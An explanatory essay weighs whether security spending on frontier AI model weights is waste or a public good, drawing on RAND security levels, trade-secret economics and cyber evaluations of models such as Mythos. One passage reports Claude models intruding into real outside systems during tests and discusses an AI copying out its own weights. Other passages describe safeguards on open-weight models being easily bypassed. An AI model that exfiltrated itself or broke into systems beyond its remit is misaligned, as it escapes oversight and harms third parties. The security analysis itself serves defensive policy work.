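# Is security spending on frontier AI model weights social waste or a public good?

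## What are model weights, and what does it cost to keep them secret?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend large sums to produce them, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Developers therefore guard the weights of their frontier models, the most capable at a given time, with encryption, access rules, staff vetting and physical security.

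Economists have long doubted that firms' spending on secrecy does society much good. On the classic view, the theft of a secret moves value from one party to another and leaves the total about the same, so money spent guarding it produces nothing. That view is harder to apply to frontier AI weights, because a thief could use them to harm people who have no stake in the company. Security that prevents such harm starts to look like a public good, a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be excluded from. Which description fits better depends largely on the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it.

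A language model repeatedly takes in text cut into tokens (short pieces of words), runs a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions over them, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. The program that carries out the arithmetic is comparatively short. Most of what the developer paid for ends up in the weights, which are stored as a file.

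When customers use ChatGPT or Claude, their requests go to the company's servers, where the company can filter or log them, or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own servers without the developer's permission, which avoids these controls. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

The policy research institute RAND (2024) gives rough costs for training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for about 16 trillion tokens of output, or about 12 trillion words. A thief who takes the weights also needs the architecture, the plan of which numbers multiply which, but might be able to work it out from the weights.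 The thief doesn't need the data, the researchers or the training run.

### Theft, publication and distillation

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can still run and sell its model but is no longer the only one who can.

Some developers deliberately give up secrecy by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Published weights are as usable as stolen ones, and publication is just as permanent because nobody can recall the copies. RAND points out that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no value. A release differs from a leak in who made the decision and whether they considered the risks first, but that difference may not matter to someone harmed by misuse of the model.

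Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. The copy gains only part of the original's ability, and the copier has to supply their own model and training run. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the developer sells the model's answers. RAND lists distillation among the ways of stealing a model, but defending against it takes different measures, such as capping how many requests one account can make.

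### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for weight security comes from the same RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and compiled 38 routes an attacker could take to a model's weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-in. The experts helped score how feasible each route is for five grades of attacker, and the researchers assigned each defensive measure to the lowest grade at which the attack it counters becomes realistic.

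| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Multifactor login, prompt software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
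| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to top-secret systems, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, and a gap in one defense can make the others ineffective. RAND stresses that spending more against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another. Excellent software security, for example, is worth little if a forgotten second copy of the weights sits on a less secure machine. A developer can therefore spend a lot and still get very little protection, which matters when judging a security budget.

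The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some held that SL3 measures would already stop everybody, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. One reason for the pessimism is that states reuse their tools. A zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already owns a stock of such flaws pays far less for each additional use. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach with the products and methods then on the market.

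The levels also don't determine which level a given model needs. They describe how much effort each degree of protection takes, but someone else has to judge how much protection is worth having.

### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the AI companies, tried to specify the top level in enough detail for an engineer to build it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, describes the attacker to defend against as roughly 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

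One proposed defense against that attacker is a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller zones that hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run there, and each enclave must fit within a single building.

A cap on how fast data can leave the enclave provides much of the protection. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a slow exit protects them even from a thief who controls the machines. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes up two terabytes and the enclave lets out one megabyte a second. The thief would need about 23 days to get the file out and would have to go unnoticed throughout. But the cap slows legitimate transfers just as much, and companies that train one model across several sites need to exchange enormous updates between them. Under the draft, anything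 above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. They suggest carrying updates between sites once a day, but call the idea speculative.

Companies cannot buy some of what they would need today. Current AI chips depend partly on the computer around them to keep their memory private, and their makers do not promise security against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government powers. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, with companies able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. A developer that follows the plan would pay early for preparations it might never use, because it could not add buildings and chip features quickly later.

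The draft's contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that the companies take the project seriously. Their participation does not commit either company to anything, since the acknowledgments state that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents.

### Money and slower research

Part of the cost of security is ordinary spending on staff, hardware and facilities. As a developer moves up the security scale, it hires security engineers, guards and investigators, pays outside teams to attack its systems, and buys special hardware. At the top level, it also builds shielded buildings with double-door entrances. RAND finds that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

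Strong security costs money, and it also restricts how researchers work. They work faster when many of them can load the weights, run any code on them and copy results wherever convenient, and strong security takes away those freedoms. Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council, points in particular to isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

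The slowdown from access rules could easily cost a developer more than a large security payroll. As a hypothetical example, if a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and its access rules slow the work by 5 percent, it loses about $500 million worth of research a year. A thousand security engineers at $400,000 each would cost $400 million.

Experts disagree about how much securing weights slows research. Some of RAND's experts said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data, which some considered almost no burden and others thought would cripple legitimate work. Better tools can reduce the conflict between security and research. Most researchers need to use a model or run experiments on it, and few need to read the raw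 file, so a narrow software interface can serve most of them without exposing the weights.

The cost of keeping weights secret also depends on what the model is for. A model on a network with no outside connections cannot answer customers over the internet, so full isolation means giving up its sales. A model used only by the developer's own staff has no sales to lose. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose AI does most of its AI research and whose best model earns more through internal use than through sales. Internal-only models already exist. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, known only as Model 2, which is more capable than the company's Mythos 5.

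### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with security reviews of the companies, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Rosen, who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither is fully at SL3. If that is right, they can keep out most criminals, but a determined state could probably get in.

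Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the method, because outsiders can miss defences that a company does not advertise, but they can also miss weaknesses. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

The objection matters less than it might, because Anthropic has conceded most of its substance. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described the accompanying security measures as protection against non-state attackers. By Faisal's account, the company went further in its August 2026 risk report and called its security for models at or above that level of capability not good enough. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together new zero-days, from the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer meets that bar and that it is investing heavily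 to get there. RAND's definition of SL3 includes insider threats, so a company that cannot promise to stop its most sophisticated insiders is plausibly a little short of SL3, which is about where the disputed assessments put Anthropic.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of their models and what they spend on protecting them. She told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Faisal and Mehta report her view without a budget figure, so the size of the mismatch is hard to judge. Her view is at least plausible, because a company that weighs only its own losses will spend less than the public would like if the public bears much of the harm. Still, the companies could not close the whole gap between SL3 and SL5 by spending more, since parts of SL5 require chips and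 vetting powers that no developer has. SL4 is therefore a better test of whether they are underspending.

### Thefts on the public record

By mid-2024 RAND knew of at least one leak, and perhaps two, that had put a leading model permanently out of its developer's control. It cites press reports on Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers, and the copies leaked from those recipients rather than through a break-in at either developer's data centre.

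In other incidents, intruders did not get the weights. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of the tip. If the contractors had taken the weights instead of a key, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

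A model could also steal its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI that tries to copy its weights out of the company as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. The intrusions involved some of the skills a model would need to escape, though none of them was an escape.

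A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the great majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole weights would have good reason to use them quietly, and the leaks that come to light tend to be the ones where somebody posted the file.

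### The economic terms

A car theft illustrates the terms economists use here. Suppose a thief takes a car that its owner values at $10,000 and sells it to a buyer who values it at $7,000. The owner's private loss is $10,000. Of this, $7,000 is a transfer, because the thief and the buyer together gain that much. The remaining $3,000 is deadweight loss, which is value lost with no matching gain to anyone. The hours the thief spent looking for an easy target are also deadweight loss. So is the $100 steering lock the owner buys afterwards, if it only prevents a transfer, because the steel and labour could have made something useful.

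Now suppose the thief hits a pedestrian while driving away and causes $50,000 of injury. External harm is the net cost of the theft to everyone except the owner. Here it is $50,000 minus the $7,000 that the thief and the buyer gained, or $43,000. Without the accident, it would have been minus $7,000, because other people gained on balance. The cost to society is private loss plus external harm, which is $53,000 with the accident and $3,000 without it, ignoring the thief's time and the cost of the lock. Many people find it perverse to count a thief's gain as a gain, but the classic argument depends on doing so.

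A streetlamp above parking spaces is a public good. It deters thieves from every car beneath it, and protecting one car doesn't reduce the protection of the others. Nobody can limit the light to the owners who paid for it, so each owner would prefer that someone else buy it.

With weights, the private loss is mainly the business that a developer loses once others can run its model. This may be far less than the cost of training, because the developer still has its own copy. The transfer is the gain to the thief and the thief's customers. The vault, its staff and the slower research correspond to the steering lock, but cost much more. The pedestrian corresponds to anyone the thief attacks with the model, and that group could be very large. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by leading AI companies threatened cryptographic systems now in use. Faisal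 notes that an adversary who stole those discoveries could in theory unlock huge amounts of sensitive data. The people harmed may never have dealt with the company that was robbed, and would have had no say in its security.

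## Why do economists call private precautions against theft a waste?

In the car example, most of the stolen value only changed hands, while the thief's hours and the owner's steering lock were a pure loss. The economist Gordon Tullock built a theory on that observation. By the 1960s economists had published a series of estimates of what monopolies and tariffs cost society, all of them very small. Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, argued that these estimates left out what people spend to win transfers and to resist them. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, explains that a transfer becomes a social cost when people use up real resources trying to capture it.

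Suppose a burglar takes a total of $1,000 a year from the ten houses on a street, spending time worth $300 to do it. The $1,000 has only moved from the households to the burglar, so society has lost just the $300. Now each household starts spending $50 a year on locks, and the burglar gives up. The households are better off because they pay $500 to save $1,000, but society is $200 worse off because it spends $500 on locks to avoid wasting $300 worth of time.

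### From burglary to trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as a customer list, a business plan or a manufacturing process. Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, applied the economics of theft to it. They begin with what the firm itself wants. Let L be the firm's loss if the secret gets out. Let p be the chance that someone steals it, and q the chance that it gets out lawfully, either by accident or because a competitor takes the product apart and works out how it was made (reverse engineering). The firm spends x on lowering p and y on lowering q, and tries to keep this total as small as possible:

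L* = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) + pq]L + x + y

The term in brackets is the chance that the secret leaks by at least one route. The firm does best if it raises x until one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

Suppose a secret is worth $100 million to a firm and has a 20 percent chance of getting out lawfully. A $1 million guard system that cuts the risk of theft by two percentage points saves an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $1.6 million, so the firm buys it. If the chance of the secret getting out lawfully were 60 percent, the system would save only $0.8 million and the firm would not buy it, because preventing theft is worth less when the secret is likely to get out anyway.

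If courts start punishing theft, the threat deters some thieves, so p falls without any spending by the firm. The next dollar spent on guards then prevents less theft, so the firm buys fewer guards. Friedman and colleagues accept that public and private spending could in theory reinforce each other, but think this is unlikely.

The law is also cheaper than guards. A would-be thief who obeys it saves the cost of the theft, while an owner has to pay for every lock. The usual illustration is *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which a competitor hired a pilot to photograph a half-built chemical plant from the air. Outlawing such flights saves the price of the flight and of a temporary roof over the building site.

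The same reasoning explains why the law allows some ways of learning a competitor's secret. A firm can avoid carelessly revealing a secret far more cheaply than competitors can screen everything they hear for other people's secrets. Reverse engineering takes skill and often leads to a better product. Friedman and colleagues therefore think it makes sense for courts to punish mainly the methods that provoke expensive defences.

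The paper's case that precautions are wasteful depends most on its claim that L, the firm's loss if its secret is stolen, is a private cost but not necessarily a social one. Competitors could put the secret to productive use, and consumers would benefit. A firm that spends money to reduce its own expected losses is therefore not clearly benefiting society.

### What precautions prove, and what they cost

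Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge as well as an academic, had to decide in the same year how much a firm must do to guard its own secrets. Rockwell made printing presses for newspapers and sold replacement parts for them. DEV, a competitor run by a former Rockwell employee, turned out to have 100 of Rockwell's part drawings. Rockwell had fired another employee after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant, and he then joined DEV.

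A lower court threw out Rockwell's suit, ruling that the company had guarded its drawings too loosely for them to count as secret. Rockwell kept them in a vault, and its engineers had to sign them out and promise confidentiality. But 200 engineers could make copies, outside machine shops kept their copies after finishing a job, and tens of thousands of copies were in circulation.

Posner (1991) revived the suit in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*. He reasoned that precautions matter to a court largely as evidence. If a firm guards a secret well, a rival who has it probably didn't get it innocently. Guarding the secret also suggests that it is worth something, since a firm would hardly pay to protect worthless information. This matters because courts are too expensive to use for protecting worthless secrets.

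But a firm can supply that evidence without sealing itself off, and beyond some point security gets in the way of the work. Posner imagines Rockwell banning copies, so that a team of engineers has to share a single drawing and outside machine shops cannot make parts. He concludes that "perfect security is not optimum security". AI developers face the same problem when they restrict who can load a model's weights.

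Posner's test is whether more security would have been worth its cost. The benefits he lists go to the firm, mainly by helping it prove its case, and he leaves out harm to outsiders. That seems right for printing presses, since a rival with the drawings can do little except sell cheaper parts.

### Law that lets firms share

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, adds that walls hurt a firm by keeping out people it would like to let in. In *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (2008), he argues that trade-secret law makes firms less secretive. A firm that can sue is freer to show its process to a supplier or a new employee. It can also sell an idea more easily, because buyers won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, and an inventor with no legal protection can't safely show it to them.

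Walls also cost more than lawsuits because a firm has to build them around every secret, while it goes to court only over the few that someone steals. Lemley admits that a single wall around many secrets may be cheaper than suing over each one, but he thinks this rarely helps because firms have to share most good secrets with outsiders. A single wall may suit frontier developers better than most firms, since a few very large files hold much of what they need to protect and customers never need to receive those files.

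Lemley cites Robert Sherwood's 1990 study of business in Mexico and Brazil, where firms could not count on the courts to protect secrets. Some firms built walls and hired armed guards. Some were also reluctant to contract out work that others would have done better, and some hired relatives over more capable strangers. American cereal makers, who cannot patent a recipe, run their own machine shops for a similar reason.

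These examples fit Lemley's argument, but they don't isolate the effect of the law. Countries with weak courts may also have more ordinary crime, which is reason enough to hire a guard. The reluctance to use outside contractors is better evidence, because burglary wouldn't explain it.

### The argument as four premises

Put together, the case against private precautions runs as follows:

1. The loss from a theft falls on the owner.
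2. The gains of the thief and the thief's customers offset that loss.
3. The law can deter theft, or compensate the owner, for less than the cost of guarding the secret.
4. Precautions therefore serve only to shift who holds the value.

If all of this is true, an owner left alone will spend too much on precautions, because the owner counts the whole private loss even though little or none of it is a loss to society. Nobody in this literature concludes that every lock is a waste, and Posner requires firms to take reasonable precautions before a court will help them. Economists object to precautions such as the roof over the building site, which the firm would not need if it could rely on a court.

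Friedman and colleagues say only that other people's gains offset part of the owner's loss, which is weaker than the second premise as listed. They also accept that theft weakens the incentive to invent. Firms that expect to lose their secrets will spend less on finding new ones, and the public will miss out on the inventions that would have resulted. Posner and Lemley give this more weight and treat protecting invention as a main purpose of the law.

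Friedman and colleagues deal with the problem by supposing that the public's gain from competition now might cancel out its loss of inventions later. The ordinary economics of theft would then apply to stolen secrets. The paper offers no evidence that the two effects cancel out, and it calls its analysis tentative and speculative. Besen and Raskind (1991), who introduced the same issue of the journal, were less confident that intellectual property law is efficient and thought that only more data could settle the matter.

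Theft weakens the incentive to work and invent, which justifies some security spending but is a weak reason to want more than owners already choose. Shavell (1991) makes this point about ordinary work in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*. People who work less because thieves take part of the proceeds bear that loss themselves, so they should already account for it when they buy locks. This is only partly true for inventions, because customers also lose when a firm gives up on a new product.

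### Locks that help or harm the neighbours

Shavell mainly asks whether people spend the right amount on locks, and he finds that they can spend too much or too little. He models a world with no police or courts, where households protect themselves and thieves choose how hard to work. As households spend more on precautions, both the chance of a break-in and the amount stolen fall. A precaution can reduce what the thief gets away with, send the thief to another house, or make theft in general less rewarding so that thieves do less of it.

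The table shows which of these benefits each party counts. A prime marks the change when everyone spends one more dollar on precautions, and p₁ is the change in a household's own risk when it alone spends the extra dollar. Each party stops spending when the last dollar yields exactly a dollar of the benefits it counts.

| Who decides | Benefits counted | Where spending stops |
|---|---|---|
| One household, with a hidden safe | Less taken in a break-in | −p s′ = 1 |
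| One household, with bars on the windows | Less taken, and the thief goes elsewhere | −p₁ s − p s′ = 1 |
| All households together | Less taken, and fewer break-ins | −p′ s − p s′ = 1 |
| Society, including the thieves | Fewer break-ins | −p′ s = 1 |

Society gains from fewer break-ins even if theft is only a transfer, because thieves keep going until the effort they put into their last burglary is worth as much as what they take. If that burglary would have yielded $1,000, preventing it saves about $1,000 worth of effort. In Shavell's example, a precaution that makes a $1,000 theft 10 percent less likely is worth $100 to society, the same as the deterrence is worth to the household. The locks on the street of ten houses looked so wasteful because the burglar there made a large profit on an average job. They would look less wasteful if burglars had to work harder for what they took.

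Bars on the windows can push a thief to the house next door. The owner counts that as a benefit even though the neighbour loses by it, so people may buy too many bars. Hidden safes make burglary less profitable everywhere, but people may buy too few of them because one household's safe lowers the average profit so little that the household ignores the effect.

The best-known evidence on hidden precautions concerns LoJack, a radio transmitter concealed in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one. LoJack was introduced in Massachusetts in 1986 and had spread to 12 markets by the end of 1994. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) used this gradual spread to estimate its effect on people who had not bought the device.

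NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that every three Lojack transmitters installed in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had the device, against roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall. The average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000, and the arrest rate was three times as high. In Los Angeles alone, the signals led police to 53 workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts.

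Buyers get only a small part of this benefit. Suppose an uninsured car has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. The transmitter saves its owner about $60 a year, or 2 percent of the $3,000 difference in losses. It also prevents a third of a theft somewhere in the city, worth about $1,300 to other owners. Ayres and Levitt put the direct benefit to the owner and insurer at less than 10 percent of the total, and estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more unit was 15 times its cost. Insurers gave discounts for LoJack, but they were far too small to get enough people to install it.

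Car thefts fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after LoJack arrived, though these figures also include the effects of whatever else changed in those cities. Rates of other crimes hardly moved, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation and suggests that car thieves didn't simply switch to burglary.

The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars carried it. Ford installed it free in selected new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this heavily. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to compare each model's risk before and after Ford began installing it. Theft risk fell by 48 percent for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year.

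The visible precaution shifted some thefts onto strangers, as Shavell's model predicts, but it prevented far more than it shifted. The records exclude uninsured cars, and the method is reliable only if nothing else changed the risk to those models at the same time. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the difference from the American results to what the thieves could observe.

### The premises that frontier weights put in doubt

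Unlike Rockwell's drawings, a frontier model's weights could help a thief attack outsiders. If such attacks are likely or serious, the owner does not bear the whole loss.

A leaked model could be useful to many people who would never harm anyone with it, just as consumers gain when a rival learns how to make a product more cheaply. Whether those gains offset the loss depends on how they compare with the harm from misuse, and on how much less developers would invest in new models if they expected them to leak.

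Confidence in the law depends on courts being able to find thieves and make them pay. Intelligence services are among those most likely to steal model weights, and they have little to fear from a lawsuit. Trade-secret damages also go to the developer, though the theft may have harmed others more.

Security that keeps a model away from someone who would use it to do damage prevents that damage as well as a transfer of value. Its benefit to society also depends on whether attackers give up or turn to a less careful developer.

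## Whom does a stolen frontier model harm besides its developer?

A thief who runs a stolen model on other servers escapes the developer's filters, logs and account bans. The only remaining protection for potential victims is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

That training is not much of an obstacle. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who hold a model's weights can often easily reverse it. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, its testers got past the occasional refusal by repeating the task. AISI was writing about published weights, but the same is true of stolen ones.

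The developer also loses the chance to correct its mistakes. If someone finds a new way to get dangerous answers out of Claude, Anthropic can block that method for every customer at once, but it cannot update a stolen copy or any copies the thief distributes. A state that keeps the weights to itself gives fewer people access to the model than a hacker who posts them online, though those people may be more capable.

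The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, cites analyses in which AI companies found state-linked groups using AI tools in their cyber operations. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards protect much less once somebody else has the weights.

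### What Mythos adds to an attack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

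Anthropic expected other models to gain these skills soon and wanted defenders to have them first. It gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. They then found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Anyone who stole Mythos that week would have had the same tool while most of those flaws were still unfixed. There are many potential victims because a few pieces of software run on a vast number of machines. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most organisations in the programme, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The figure is a guess about a very bad case, made by a company that had just built the programme around that danger.

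Independent tests support a good part of Anthropic's account. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos completed 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

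The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The results are better evidence of the danger to a small firm that has neglected its security than of the danger to a large bank.

The research group Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of this ability was new. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to break in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building. It puts Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

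The improvement in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

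Using such a model well also takes skill, which security staff have had to learn, but the need for skill may not protect anyone. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026) that hostile hackers won't face the same learning curve because they already know how attacks work.

### What the thief could do anyway

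A theft causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. Suppose a criminal group does $20 million of damage a month with the best open-weight model and would do $50 million with a stolen frontier model. The theft adds $30 million a month. If somebody releases an equally good open-weight model after five months, the theft adds $150 million of harm in total, although the group did $250 million of damage in that time.

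Some sceptics think Mythos adds little to what cheap models can do. Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave only the relevant code to small, inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. All eight models spotted one of the flaws, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one model worked out the full explanation of the other flaw, which was much harder.

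*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these models got very detailed context, including which code to look at and hints about the kind of flaw to look for. Fort's article concedes that the experiments don't show that open models can find a flaw and turn it into an attack by themselves. Fort later gave six of the models a corrected version of the code. Three of them reported a flaw in it every time, and only one never did.

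The reply seems mostly right about what the experiment shows. An attacker facing a large program doesn't know which part to isolate, and a model that also flags safe code leaves someone to check every report. Mythos can test suspected flaws by trying to build an exploit, which is probably why it raises fewer false alarms. But Fort's broader claim, that the system around a model matters as much as the model, has some support. AISLE has used a range of models to find more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. A skilled group that builds a similar system would gain less from stealing Mythos than the test scores suggest.

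The free alternatives have also improved since April. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other researchers found something similar.

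Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before all users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack took about $1,000 of computing. Anybody can now download a model that does this, so a thief who wants to attack browsers has less reason to steal a frontier model.

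How much a thief gains also depends on which models it can already use. Without the stolen model, a criminal gang would have to use whatever is public or try to trick a commercial model into helping. A government whose own companies build strong models may already have access to better ones than the public does, and so gain less from the theft. A government without such companies may gain a lot.

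### How long the thief stays ahead

The thief's advantage shrinks when someone publishes an equally good model, which limits how long the harm lasts. Researchers measure this limit as the open-model lag, the time until a published model matches a given closed one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days between its release and the earlier date when a closed model on the market first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, came out on 4 November and matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

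Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, drew more attention than its successor, K3.1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of web-design tests. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and Willison (2026) reports that the download was 1.56 terabytes.

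Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked it to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into full control of the program, and it failed every time. The strongest models succeeded with 20 of the flaws on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

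Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had managed before Mythos. It was less reliable than Mythos, but anyone could download it 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Other estimates of the lag vary widely:

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
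| CAISI, spring 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions and only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. For hacking, where the evidence of harm is strongest, about half a year is a reasonable estimate of the gap. AISI measured 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap may be shrinking.

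These figures count from the day a closed model goes on sale. A thief gets a longer lead by taking a model that the developer is still using only internally, and hardly any by taking one that has been on sale for five months. An intruder who stays inside the developer's network could also take each new model as it appears and never fall back to the public level.

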